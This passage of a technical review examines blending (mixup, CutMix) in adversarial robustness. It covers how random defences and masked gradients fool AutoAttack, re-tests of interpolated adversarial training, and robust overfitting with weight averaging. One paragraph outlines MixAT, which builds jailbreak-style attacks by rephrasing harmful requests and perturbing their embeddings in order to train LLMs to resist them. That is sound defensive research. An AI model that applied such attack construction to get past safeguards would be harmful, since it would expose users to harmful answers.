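The results were less clear for DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model. Robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise each time, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% with two alternating patterns. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the deterministic removal of noise. The defence may be weaker than this suggests, because the second noise pattern, which raised accuracy from 67% to 83%, seems more likely to disrupt the attack than to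 make the classifier much safer.

In a presentation of the 2022 results, Gao noted that random pre-processing still makes black-box attacks harder. That helps a defender whose model is secret, but it also makes these attacks less useful to evaluators, who use them as one way to detect masked gradients.

### Where AutoAttack fails

AutoAttack relies on the black-box Square Attack to find adversarial examples that its gradient attacks miss. *Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each of AutoAttack's parts contributed on four published models. Square Attack added essentially nothing on three adversarially trained models, but raised AutoAttack's success rate by about 10 points on a fourth model with masked gradients. A defence that masks gradients and also disrupts black-box searches could therefore appear robust to the whole suite when it isn't.

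Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built such a defence to demonstrate the problem. They put a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier and trained only the front part, very briefly. It left images almost unchanged but made the gradients nearly useless to an attacker. They then combined three of these models into an ensemble that picks one at random for each query. The table gives accuracies in per cent on 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, for classifiers that had first undergone adversarial training at 2/255:

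| System | Unaltered | After gradient attacks | After adding Square Attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 95.2 | 92.4 | 41.0 | 15.2 |
| Random ensemble of three | 94.4 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 18.2 |

Square Attack exposed much of the single model's weakness but almost none of the ensemble's. The adaptive attack, which exploited how little the front part changes the image, worked about equally well on both. The margin of error is 2.5 points on the ensemble's AutoAttack score and 3.6 points on its adaptive score, so sampling error can't explain the gap between them.

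AutoAttack failed because of the combination of randomness and masked gradients; it doesn't fail on every random system. Boytsov and colleagues also built ensembles of three different architectures without the masking front end. These ensembles were about 65% accurate under plain PGD but only 29% to 47% accurate under AutoAttack, slightly below the individual models' average accuracy under PGD.

Users can easily miss this. AutoAttack has a mode for random models, but that mode contains only gradient attacks, and the program just prints a warning suggesting it. *RobustBench* avoids the issue by not accepting random models.

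### What a sound test needs

A test of a random blending defence should use the same network without blending at prediction time as its baseline. Mixup inference looked strong mainly because nobody had yet shown that its accuracy could fall to that level. The attack should target the full averaged prediction, with enough random draws to give stable gradients. The evaluator should check the resulting adversarial examples on fresh draws, because a perturbation may work only with the blending inputs used to create it, and should report how accuracy changes when the attacker can try repeatedly.

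A version with fixed partner images is also worth testing. Lucas and colleagues recommend such deterministic counterparts because they are easier to evaluate. If the fixed version is easy to fool and the random one isn't, the evaluator should suspect that the attack on the random version is too weak before crediting the randomness. Black-box attacks and examples transferred from the undefended network are further checks, but a high score on all of these still isn't proof of robustness, as the random ensemble showed.

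### Recent relatives

The review *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (2025) still lists mixup inference among defences that work at prediction time, but most of the closest recent methods don't use partner images. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) studies defences for models that match images with text, including one that moves an image's internal features part of the way towards an anchor point. The article proposes doing this only when the input reacts to noise in a way typical of adversarial examples, so that the features of other images stay unchanged. The combined version of mixup inference used detection for the same purpose.

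The article also finds that averaging predictions provides much of the benefit of defences that adjust the model's text prompt for each image. Weighted averaging of several predictions scored 61.55% by itself, compared with 61.09% and 61.92% for two methods that tune the prompt.

In *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) align and then average the features of slightly shifted copies of the same image. They report recovering up to 68.1% of the accuracy that attacks had removed from image classifiers. By the same measure, mixup inference recovered 44% of the lost accuracy on its strongest network under the oblivious attack, but only 3% when the attack included the blending.

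## What happens when adversarial examples are themselves blended?

Adversarial training stops iterative attacks, which blending alone does not, but it lowers standard accuracy. Several methods therefore use blending within adversarial training. Some recover much of the lost standard accuracy, and others add a few points of robust accuracy under PGD. Under AutoAttack, adding blends to plain adversarial training improves robust accuracy by about one point at most, and the best-known method is less robust than adversarial training without blends. Larger gains appear only with variants of adversarial training that are less robust to begin with.

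### Interpolated adversarial training

Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, wanted the robustness of adversarial training without most of its cost on unaltered images. Each training step of their method has four parts:

1. Blend the unaltered images of a batch and compute the loss $L_{\text{clean}}$ on the blends.
2. Attack the images of that batch with seven steps of PGD at 8/255.
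3. Blend the resulting adversarial examples, average their original labels by the same weights, and compute the loss $L_{\text{adv}}$.
4. Update the network on the average of the two losses.

In symbols, if $\delta_i$ is the perturbation that PGD finds for image $x_i$,

$$L = \tfrac12\big(L_{\text{clean}} + L_{\text{adv}}\big), \qquad L_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f(\lambda(x_i+\delta_i) + (1-\lambda)(x_j+\delta_j)),\; \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j\big)\Big],$$

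and $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the same expression without the perturbations. A second version uses manifold mixup instead. The table gives error rates in per cent for a wide network on CIFAR-10, with all attacks at 8/255:

| Training | Unaltered | FGSM | 7-step PGD | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.43 | 56.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Mixup | 3.25 | 32.6 | 92.8 | 99.3 |
| Adversarial | 12.32 | 41.9 | 51.0 | 54.9 |
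| Interpolated adversarial, mixup | 6.45 | 33.8 | 49.9 | 54.9 |
| Interpolated adversarial, manifold mixup | 6.48 | 35.2 | 50.1 | 55.2 |

Blending nearly halved the standard error of adversarial training. It also lowered the FGSM error by 8 points, but it lowered the error under seven-step PGD by only about one point and left the error under 20-step PGD unchanged. On a smaller network, a ResNet-18 variant, the standard error fell less, from 14.1% to 10.1%. On SVHN, the mixup version raised the wide network's error under 20-step PGD from 53.5% to 58.4%, although the manifold version did not.

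Lamb and colleagues also varied the maximum perturbation size for the smaller CIFAR-10 network. Under 20 steps of PGD, the mixup version had lower error than the adversarially trained network at 2/255 (25.6% against 28.5%) but higher error at 5/255 (45.0% against 43.7%) and 10/255 (78.5% against 74.7%). Its lead at small perturbations seems to come only from its higher accuracy on unperturbed images. At 2/255, both networks still correctly classified about 83% of the images that they had classified correctly without an attack. At 10/255, the figure was 30% for the adversarially trained network and 24% for the mixup version.

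The comparison also depends on the number of attack steps. At 5/255, the mixup version was about one point better than adversarial training against five PGD steps but 1.7 points worse against a thousand.

### How much of the gain comes from clean samples?

Half of the loss in this method comes from unaltered images, which could improve standard accuracy without any blending. Lamb and colleagues say that their adversarial training baseline also used both unaltered and adversarial images. If so, unaltered images alone can't explain the drop in standard error from 12.32% to 6.45%. The network of Mądry and colleagues, which trained only on adversarial examples, had a standard error of 12.7%, close to that of the baseline. The two networks differ slightly in size, so this is only a rough check.

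None of the published experiments blends only the clean half or only the adversarial half of the training data. So it's possible that blending the clean half produces most of the gain in standard accuracy, and that blending the adversarial half contributes little or even does harm.

Lamb and colleagues offer a different explanation. They froze the features of trained networks and trained a small extra network to fit 10,000 random binary labels from them, which is easier when the features preserve more incidental detail. The extra network fitted 92% of the labels on features from ordinary training, 97% after adversarial training, 64% after manifold mixup and 71% after manifold mixup combined with adversarial training. It seems that adversarial training preserves more incidental detail than ordinary training and that blending removes it. This fits the improvement in standard accuracy but has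 no direct bearing on robustness.

An extension of the robustness theorem of Zhang, Deng and colleagues covers images that an attacker has already perturbed. It shows that the blended adversarial loss is approximately an upper bound on the loss when a further small perturbation is added to the original one. The extension has the same limits as the original theorem and also makes the demanding assumption that the network classifies every *perturbed* training image correctly.

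### Blend first or attack first?

Interpolated adversarial training attacks two images and then averages them, which weakens the attack. Suppose that PGD has moved each pixel by the full 8/255, up or down, and that $\lambda = 0.7$. The blended pixel moves by 8/255 where the two perturbations have the same direction, but by $(0.7 \times 8 - 0.3 \times 8)/255 = 3.2/255$ where they have opposite directions. If the directions are unrelated, the average shift is 5.6/255, or 6/255 when averaged over all mixing weights with $\alpha = 1$. PGD also chose both perturbations for the original images, so they may not follow the direction in which the loss rises fastest at the blend.

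In *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020) attack images after blending them rather than before. Their method, M-TLAT, blends two images and then perturbs the blend towards a chosen target class. The label records the two original classes, the target and the strength of the perturbation. Each batch also contains unperturbed blends. Laugros and colleagues report better robustness with this order, and argue that attacking first doubles the number of perturbations to compute. The doubling doesn't seem necessary if both images in a blend come from the same attacked batch, as in the algorithm of Lamb and colleagues.

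The most direct test of the order comes from Lau, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses*. Their method blends two images and then attacks the blend in two ways at once. One perturbation changes the pixels, as usual. The other changes the image's code in a flow-based model, an image generator that can run backwards and so recover an exact code for any image. Small changes to this code alter an image in ways that resemble natural variation, which pixel noise doesn't. With generator $G$ and blend $\tilde{x}$, the training loss is

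$$\max_{\delta,\,\kappa}\; \ell\big(f(G(G^{-1}(\tilde{x}) + \kappa) + \delta),\, \tilde{y}\big),$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the pixels and $\kappa$ the change to the code, each within its own limit. Lau and colleagues added the components one at a time. The accuracies in per cent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training | Unaltered | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, pixels only | 84.15 | 49.85 | 44.71 |
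| Adversarial, pixels and code | 82.75 | 53.15 | 47.47 |
| The same, then blending | 83.08 | 53.12 | 47.59 |
| Blending, then the same attack | 83.16 | 53.68 | 47.58 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from attacking both pixels and code. Under AutoAttack, blending adds about 0.1 points and the order makes no difference. Lau and colleagues consider the order important, mainly because it makes a half-point difference under PGD.

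Their experiment may understate the effect of blending, though, because it used a mixing parameter of 0.1. At that setting, about seven blends in ten give one of the two images a weight below 3%, so most blends are practically single images.

### Guided interpolation

*Guided Interpolation for Adversarial Training* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that adversarial training needs predictions that stay constant around each image and change sharply between classes, whereas mixup rewards predictions that change steadily between the two images it blends. The paper illustrates this with CIFAR-10 images reduced to two dimensions, where adversarial training gave a sharp transition between aeroplanes and trucks and adding mixup made it gradual.

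A steady change in a classifier's output between two images doesn't by itself put the decision boundary within an attacker's reach. If the images differ by 0.25 at every pixel, a budget of 8/255 allows an attacker to move only one eighth of the way from one to the other. A classifier that is perfectly linear between them would still give the right class a probability of about 87% at that point. But the drop in confidence makes it easier for a perturbation in a more harmful direction to change the prediction.

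The argument also fits poorly with the findings of Yang and colleagues, who linked more gradual transitions to higher robust accuracy. Neither group varied the sharpness of the transition while keeping everything else fixed, so it's hard to say which is right.

Chen and colleagues have a second reason for choosing blends carefully. They call a training image attackable if PGD can make the current network misclassify it. As training goes on, fewer images are attackable, and robust test accuracy starts to fall at about the time when their share drops quickly. (The existence of attackable images also means that the assumption in Lamb and colleagues' theorem doesn't hold exactly.) Their method tries to keep up the supply:

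1. During each pass through the data, the program notes which original images are attackable.
2. In the next pass, it picks random pairs from this set and blends each pair equally, with $\lambda = 0.5$ for images and labels.
3. It attacks the blends with ten steps of PGD, just as it attacks the original images.
4. It trains on equal numbers of attacked originals and attacked blends.

In the main experiments, blending starts only after an initial period of plain adversarial training. A blend counts as attackable if the attacked network predicts neither of the blend's two classes. Nearly 90% of the guided blends were attackable, compared with a much smaller share of the random ones.

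Chen and colleagues then tried different fixed weights. Accuracies are again in per cent, and the last column refers to PGD with the Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss, which compares the score of the right class with the highest score of any other class:

| Smaller mixing weight | Unaltered | 20-step PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blending | 81.72 | 51.05 | 49.86 |
| 0.1 | 84.42 | 47.88 | 46.85 |
| 0.3 | 83.73 | 52.27 | 48.88 |
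| 0.5 | 81.59 | 53.57 | 50.07 |

Equal blends gave the most robust network, and very unequal ones gave a less robust network than no blending. Random weights between 0 and 1 also did worse than equal weights under PGD. Chen and colleagues attribute this to linearity, but equal blends don't prevent linear behaviour; they only don't require it. A straight line from 1 to 0 passes through 0.5 at the midpoint, so it fits the two images and their equal blend perfectly. Unequal blends also resemble the original images more closely, so they may add less new information.

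### Adversarial vertex mixup

All of these methods blend two different photographs. Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020), in *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, blend an image with a point derived from the image itself. PGD first finds a perturbation $\delta$ for an image $x$. The program then continues in the same direction to an "adversarial vertex", and trains on a random point between the two:

$$x_{\text{av}} = x + \gamma\delta, \qquad \hat{x} = a\,x + (1-a)\,x_{\text{av}}, \qquad \hat{y} = a\,\phi(y,\lambda_1) + (1-a)\,\phi(y,\lambda_2).$$

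The weight $a$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The function $\phi(y,\lambda)$ softens the label by giving the right class the value $\lambda$ and sharing the rest equally among the other classes. For CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues used $\gamma = 2$, $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.1$. With ten classes, this gives the following labels for a pixel that PGD has moved by the full budget:

| Training point | Change to the pixel | Right class | Each other class |
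|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Adversarial example | 8/255 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial vertex | 16/255 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At the vertex, the label contains no information about the class. The network is therefore trained to become steadily less confident along the attack direction while still favouring the right class well beyond the perturbation budget. Confidence changes gradually, as in mixup, but along a direction that an attacker would take. Half of the training points lie further out than the adversarial example.

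The method grew out of a toy model of overfitting. An input has one reliable feature and $d$ weak ones, and because the training set is small, $c$ of the weak features look as reliable as the good one. Adversarial training then drives the weights of the remaining weak features to zero. Lee and colleagues calculated that the weights with the least variable score on new data would give each of those features

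$$\frac{c}{cd + 2c + 1}.$$

With $d = 10$ and $c = 2$, that weight is 0.08 for each of the eight features that training discards, or 64% of the total. Softened labels are meant to stop training before it discards them. However, the criterion measures only how much the score varies, and doesn't account for weak features also contributing less to telling the classes apart. The toy model makes the overfitting plausible but doesn't show that softer labels are the right way to fix it.

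Compared with adversarial training on a wide CIFAR-10 network, the method raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 46.3% to 58.2%, and standard accuracy from 86.9% to 93.2%. Softening the labels alone gained 4.5 points under the same attack. When the attack used the CW loss, the method's advantage over adversarial training fell from 11.9 points to 6.3, and it beat softened labels by only 3.0 points.

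The way the network was trained may explain this difference. An attack on the cross-entropy can increase the loss by lowering the probability of the right class, even if no other class overtakes it. If a network has learned to become unsure without changing its answer, such an attack can increase the loss a lot without causing a mistake. The CW loss focuses on the strongest competing class. Lee and colleagues warn that the method may not withstand attacks that differ from those used in training.

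They tried to address this by combining it with Feature Scatter, a form of adversarial training that uses the relationships between images in a batch to produce more varied perturbations. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 82.3% under 20-step PGD, but it was 69.5% under 100 steps with the CW loss. The combined method was also sensitive to the softened labels, and changing one of the two label values from 0.7 to 0.5 lowered accuracy under PGD to 71.6%.

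The CIFAR-100 result is stranger because FGSM slightly raised the combined system's accuracy, from 78.6% on unaltered images to 78.9%. A hundred CW steps reduced it to 31.2%. The 82% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 needs a much stronger test before anyone relies on it.

### Which gains survive AutoAttack?

The next table compares each method with the adversarial training baseline from the same article. All figures are percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the baseline before the arrow and the blending method after it. If training produced several saved versions of a network, the figures are for the best one.

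| Method and network | Tested by | Unaltered | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolated adversarial, wide | Lamb and colleagues | 87.68 → 93.55 | 45.13 → 45.11 | – |
| Interpolated adversarial, wide | Chen and colleagues | 86.73 → 95.79 | 53.66 → 50.85 | 50.96 → 11.51 |
| Interpolated adversarial, ResNet-18 | Chen and colleagues | 81.72 → 90.61 | 51.05 → 41.11 | 47.25 → 36.43 |
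| Interpolated adversarial, ResNet-18 | Lau and colleagues | 84.15 → 86.45 | 49.85 → 47.88 | 44.71 → 41.27 |
| Guided interpolation, wide | Chen and colleagues | 86.73 → 86.49 | 53.66 → 55.92 | 50.96 → 51.92 |
| Guided interpolation, ResNet-18 | Chen and colleagues | 81.72 → 81.59 | 51.05 → 53.57 | 47.25 → 47.91 |
| Joint space, ResNet-18 | Lau and colleagues | 84.15 → 83.16 | 49.85 → 53.68 | 44.71 → 47.58 |
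| Adversarial vertex mixup, wide | Lee and colleagues | 86.88 → 93.24 | 46.34 → 58.23 | – |

Re-tests of interpolated adversarial training support its gain in standard accuracy but contradict the claim that it leaves robustness unchanged. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than with plain adversarial training in all three re-tests. In the two re-tests on ResNet-18, the method gained 8.9 points of standard accuracy and lost 10.8 points of robust accuracy in one, and gained 2.3 and lost 3.4 in the other. The method seems to trade robust accuracy for standard accuracy.

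The collapse to 11.5% on the wide network is harder to interpret. Accuracy was 50.9% under PGD and 49.5% with the CW loss, so AutoAttack found adversarial examples that the other two attacks missed, which suggests masked gradients. Lamb and colleagues had checked for masking and found that transferred attacks were weaker than white-box attacks on their smaller network, and that a budget of 50/255 brought the attacker's success to 100%. But as Popovic and colleagues had argued, passing such checks doesn't prove that gradients aren't masked. The re-tested network's standard accuracy was also 2.2 points higher than the original's, so it may have ended up closer to plain mixup than Lamb and colleagues intended.

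All three re-tests come from two research groups, each of which was proposing a competing method and had little reason to tune the older one. Their baseline models also seem to have been trained on adversarial examples alone, so the comparison mixes the effect of blending with that of adding clean images. Still, the results agree in direction, and the loss of 10.8 points is too large to dismiss.

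Guided interpolation keeps some of its advantage under AutoAttack, but its gains of 2.5 and 2.3 points under PGD shrink to 0.7 and 1.0. The tables don't show how much results vary between training runs. Chen and colleagues also added guided blends to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with a penalty based on KL divergence, and gained 0.8 points under AutoAttack on a wide network and 0.4 on ResNet-18.

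The PGD gain was much larger, 8.3 points, with GAIRAT, a variant that gives more weight to images near the decision boundary. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose 2.6 points to 44.8%, still below the 51.0% of plain adversarial training on the same network. With a fast variant that trains against a single gradient step, guided blending raised accuracy by 1.9 points on ResNet-18 but lowered it by 1.8 on the wide network.

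Joint space training has the largest gain under AutoAttack, 2.9 points, but in its own ablation nearly all of that gain comes from the second perturbation. The original article on adversarial vertex mixup doesn't report an AutoAttack result. The method's advantage is smaller under the CW loss, which suggests that its gain of almost 12 points would shrink under AutoAttack, but by an unknown amount.

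### Blending adversarial text

Words can't be averaged the way pixels can, because no word lies 70% of the way from "awful" to "good". But a language model first turns each word into a list of numbers, and a training program can blend these internal representations, as manifold mixup does for images. *Better Robustness by More Coverage* (2020) combines this blending with adversarial training examples in a method called AMDA, for language models already trained on large amounts of general text.

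Blending is meant to cover more of the possible attacks. An attacker who may replace each of 20 words with one of five substitutes can produce $6^{20}$ versions of a sentence, or about 3.7 quadrillion, and no training set can include more than a tiny fraction of them. Blends of adversarial and ordinary examples fill some of the space between those examples, although many blended representations won't correspond to any real sentence, and an attacker has to submit a real one. The article reports that AMDA greatly improves robustness and leaves a fuller theoretical account to future work. Its results aren't comparable with those for images, because word substitutions have no equivalent of a pixel budget of 8/255.

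*MixAT* (2025) trains large language models to resist prompts that try to elicit harmful answers, and the "mix" in its name refers to combining two kinds of attack. It rephrases a harmful request and then perturbs the numerical representation of the rephrased text. The result is further from the original request than the other attack prompts in the comparison, and training on it improved resistance to several kinds of attack. But the method doesn't average two samples or their labels, so its success is evidence for training on more varied attacks, not for blending.

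## Does blending reduce overfitting in adversarial training?

Adversarially trained networks overfit badly, and blending is a common remedy for overfitting in ordinary training. Mixup slows the decline in robust accuracy late in training, but on its own it hasn't clearly beaten early stopping. Blending became more useful in 2021, when researchers combined CutMix with weight averaging and gained about three percentage points of robust accuracy against strong attacks. Most of that gain disappeared when they also added a million generated images to the training set.

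### Best and last checkpoints

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) coined the term "robust overfitting" in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 against PGD at 8/255 for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set, lowering the learning rate after 100 epochs and again after 150. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first drop in learning rate and ended at 48.6%, while the network kept improving on its attacked training images. Test accuracy rarely falls like this in ordinary training, so people usually train for as long as their compute allows.

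The usual way to measure the problem is to compare two checkpoints, which are saved versions of the network. The best checkpoint has the highest robust test accuracy reached at any time during training. For the last checkpoint, Rice and colleagues averaged the results of the final five epochs. Their error rates correspond to these robust accuracies in per cent, under ten-step PGD for CIFAR-10:

| Dataset and budget | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Fall |
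|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 |

Choosing a checkpoint by its test accuracy uses information that a developer shouldn't have, but in practice this makes little difference. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and stopped training a ResNet-18 when its accuracy on those images peaked. It scored 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint with the best test accuracy.

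Early stopping also changes how newer methods compare with plain adversarial training. With early stopping, plain adversarial training matched the published robust accuracy of TRADES, the variant with a KL penalty, whose 56.6% had looked like a clear advance. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. A method can therefore look several points better than its baseline just because its designers stopped training earlier.

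Smoother learning-rate schedules didn't prevent the fall, and their best checkpoints were worse. Changing the network's size didn't prevent it either. The widest network that Rice and colleagues trained was more robust than the others at both checkpoints, but its robustness still fell from 58.2% to 51.2%.

### Mixup against early stopping

Rice and colleagues then tried the usual remedies for overfitting on a ResNet-18, tuning the strength of each. The accuracies in per cent were:

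| Remedy | Robust, best | Robust, last | Standard, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on separate images | 53.3 | 53.1 | 81.8 |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 51.4 | 47.0 | 84.1 |
| Cutout | 53.3 | 51.2 | 83.2 |
| Mixup | 53.7 | 50.9 | 76.7 |
| 500,000 extra images | 59.8 | 52.9 | 77.0 |

For early stopping, the "last" columns describe the checkpoint selected using the separate images. A network trained to the end with mixup was 2.2 points less robust than that checkpoint and 5.1 points less accurate on unaltered images. Mixup's best checkpoint was 0.4 points better than early stopping, but this is weak evidence of an improvement. Its robust accuracy fluctuated between epochs, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points over the last five, and picking the highest value from a noisy series favours epochs that scored well by chance.

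The same noise makes mixup's overfitting look worse than it was. The gap of 2.8 points between its best and last checkpoints is only about twice that standard deviation, whereas the gap for the wide network without mixup was twenty times the corresponding standard deviation. Rice and colleagues also saw robust test accuracy rise steadily over training with mixup. So mixup did counteract robust overfitting, but it made the network no more robust than early stopping already had.

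Only the extra images, which a separate classifier had labelled, clearly improved on early stopping. They raised the best checkpoint's accuracy by 6.5 points. The network trained on them still needed early stopping because its accuracy varied widely between epochs.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, reached a similar conclusion about other augmentations. They didn't test mixup themselves and relied on Rice and colleagues for that. Their baseline padded each image by four pixels, cropped it at random and sometimes flipped it. They compared this with AugMix and with AutoAugment and RandAugment, which apply sequences of changes such as rotation and altered contrast. The attack combined parts of AutoAttack with a further targeted attack:

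| Augmentation | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Padding, cropping and flipping | 84.9 | 50.8 |
| AutoAugment | 86.2 | 50.4 |
| RandAugment | 85.0 | 47.4 |
| AugMix | 82.1 | 50.1 |

The baseline's robust accuracy varied by about 0.2 points across ten training runs, so the losses with AutoAugment and AugMix are small and the loss with RandAugment is large. Gowal and colleagues used each method's default settings, which its designers had mostly tuned for ordinary training on ImageNet, and noted that the methods would need further tuning to compete.

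### Averaging parameters over training

Gowal and colleagues also tested weight averaging. Alongside the network's current parameters $\theta$, the program keeps a running average $\theta'$ and updates it after every training step:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta.$$

The averaged parameters don't affect training and replace the current ones only when someone evaluates or uses the network. On CIFAR-10, averaging raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points, slightly more than TRADES did in the same study. The averaged network also stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping point mattered less.

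The decay rate $\tau$ determines how far back the average reaches. The parameters from $k$ steps ago have weight $(1-\tau)\tau^k$, which halves about every $\ln 2/(1-\tau)$ steps. With $\tau = 0.999$, that is about 690 steps, or seven epochs of CIFAR-10 in batches of 512. Averaging can therefore smooth out short-term changes, but it can't undo robust overfitting, because if accuracy declines for dozens of epochs, worse parameters gradually make up more of the average.

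That limitation suggested a use for blending. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) proposed that averaging helps more when robust accuracy stays level late in training. If so, an augmentation that only prevents the decline could be useful even if it doesn't raise the peak, because there would be more good networks to average.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and a wide network of 36 million parameters, which they trained for 400 epochs. The program blended the images first and attacked the blends afterwards. They found this order significantly better, and explained that cutting and pasting after the attack destroys the perturbations. Lau and colleagues had found no difference under AutoAttack, but with blends so light that most were practically single images. The next table gives robust accuracies in per cent at 8/255, under the same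 strong combination of attacks that Gowal and colleagues used:

| Augmentation | Without averaging | With averaging | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 49.7 | 7.5 |
| Padding and cropping | 53.7 | 54.4 | 0.8 |
| Mixup | – | 55.6 | – |
| CutMix | about 52.5 | 57.5 | about 5.0 |

CutMix gave no improvement over ordinary cropping without averaging, but was 3.1 points better with it. Ten training runs of each method varied by only 0.2 to 0.4 points, so this gain isn't due to chance. The unaveraged CutMix figure is inferred from a comparison with an ensemble rather than reported separately, and it agrees with the earlier negative findings.

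Mixup gained much less. Its 55.6% would put it 1.2 points above cropping, while its advantage in the main comparison is 0.9 points. Without averaging, mixup's robust accuracy held steady to the end of training, but it peaked well below cropping's. Cutout's peak was about as high as cropping's, but its accuracy then declined, and averaging helped it less than it helped CutMix. Even so, the averaged Cutout network did better than the mixup one.

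The row without augmentation doesn't fit the hypothesis very well. That network had the lowest robust accuracy and presumably overfitted the most, yet it gained the most from averaging, so avoiding robust overfitting can't be the only thing that makes averaging useful. Perhaps the network's best checkpoint came so early that its parameters were still changing a lot from step to step, and averaging removed that noise.

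The gain from CutMix holds up under strong attacks, unlike many of the gains from blending adversarial examples. The averaged CutMix network had 57.6% accuracy under the full AutoAttack suite, and the suite's black-box Square Attack found no adversarial examples that the earlier attacks had missed. Rebuffi and colleagues also attacked their largest CutMix network with up to 1,000 steps, and its accuracy stopped falling after about 50. These checks make masked gradients an unlikely explanation for a three-point gain, though they don't rule them out.

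The size of the network affects the result. On a ResNet-18, CutMix with averaging raised robust accuracy by 1.8 points but lowered standard accuracy by 2.6. On the wide network it improved both, and on one with 267 million parameters it raised robust accuracy from 57.2% to 60.1%. With the wide network it gained 2.0 points on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, but only 0.5 on SVHN. Rebuffi and colleagues expected the small gain on SVHN because its images often contain several digits, so a pasted rectangle can easily make the label wrong.

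### Snapshots that err on different images

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks. It helps when the networks are about equally good but make different mistakes, as in this made-up example. Each number is the lead of the right class over its strongest rival, so a negative number is a mistake:

| Image | Snapshot 1 | Snapshot 2 | Snapshot 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
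| B | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

Each snapshot gets two of the three images right, but their average gets all three right. Averaging would not have helped if all the snapshots had failed on the same image.

Rebuffi and colleagues argue that weight averaging builds such an ensemble from a single training run. For snapshots with parameters $\theta_k$ and weights $w_k$ that add up to 1, they rely on the approximation

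$$f\Big(x;\, \sum_k w_k\theta_k\Big) \approx \sum_k w_k\, f(x;\theta_k).$$

The approximation is exact if the network's output is linear in its parameters over the range that the snapshots cover. Rebuffi and colleagues justify it by noting that adversarially trained networks tend to be locally linear. However, a network can respond almost linearly to small changes in an image without responding linearly to changes in its parameters. Linearity in the parameters is more plausible late in training, when a low learning rate keeps successive snapshots close together.

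They then compared three snapshots from one CutMix run. The snapshots had roughly the same robust accuracy, but on the 10,000 test images, each made an average of 888 errors that the other two did not. That is roughly a fifth of a snapshot's errors, so an ensemble had many errors it could correct.

This count probably overstates what averaging can gain. PGD computes a separate perturbation for each snapshot, and one that fools one snapshot may not fool the others. An attacker facing the averaged network needs only one perturbation, designed to fool the average. There is also no matching count for snapshots trained with ordinary cropping, so it is unclear whether CutMix made the snapshots more diverse or only stopped them from getting worse.

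The evidence that CutMix increases diversity comes from networks trained separately. Averaging the predictions of two CutMix networks gave 56.35%, 3.8 points better than one alone. Averaging two networks trained with cropping gained only 1.3 points, from 54.44% to 55.69%. But 54.44% is also the accuracy of a single cropping network *with* weight averaging, and the single CutMix network clearly had none. If the cropping networks in the ensemble had no weight averaging either, the right baseline is 53.66% and the gain is 2.0 points, which is still smaller than the gain with CutMix.

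Varying the decay rate gives the best support for the overall explanation. With CutMix, averaging over a longer period always helped within the range tested. With cropping, the best value was $\tau = 0.9925$, at which a snapshot's weight halves in about 92 steps, or one epoch. Longer averages included too many snapshots from periods with different accuracy. These results are to be expected if averaging benefits from differences between snapshots but suffers when some are much worse.

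### Why does CutMix gain more than mixup?

Mixup's robust accuracy with averaging was highest at $\alpha = 0.2$ and fell as $\alpha$ increased. At 0.2, about half of the blends are almost identical to one of the originals, so this is much like applying a stronger blend to only some of the images. At larger values, the network began to underfit, meaning it couldn't fit even the training data well. Adversarial training is already a hard task, so augmentations that make the images harder are more likely to cause underfitting.

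CutMix and Cutout, by contrast, worked best with large changes. The best square was 20 pixels wide in a 32-by-32 image. It covers 39% of the image when it fits inside, and about 28% on average because it may extend past the edge. The amount of change therefore can't explain why mixup did worse.

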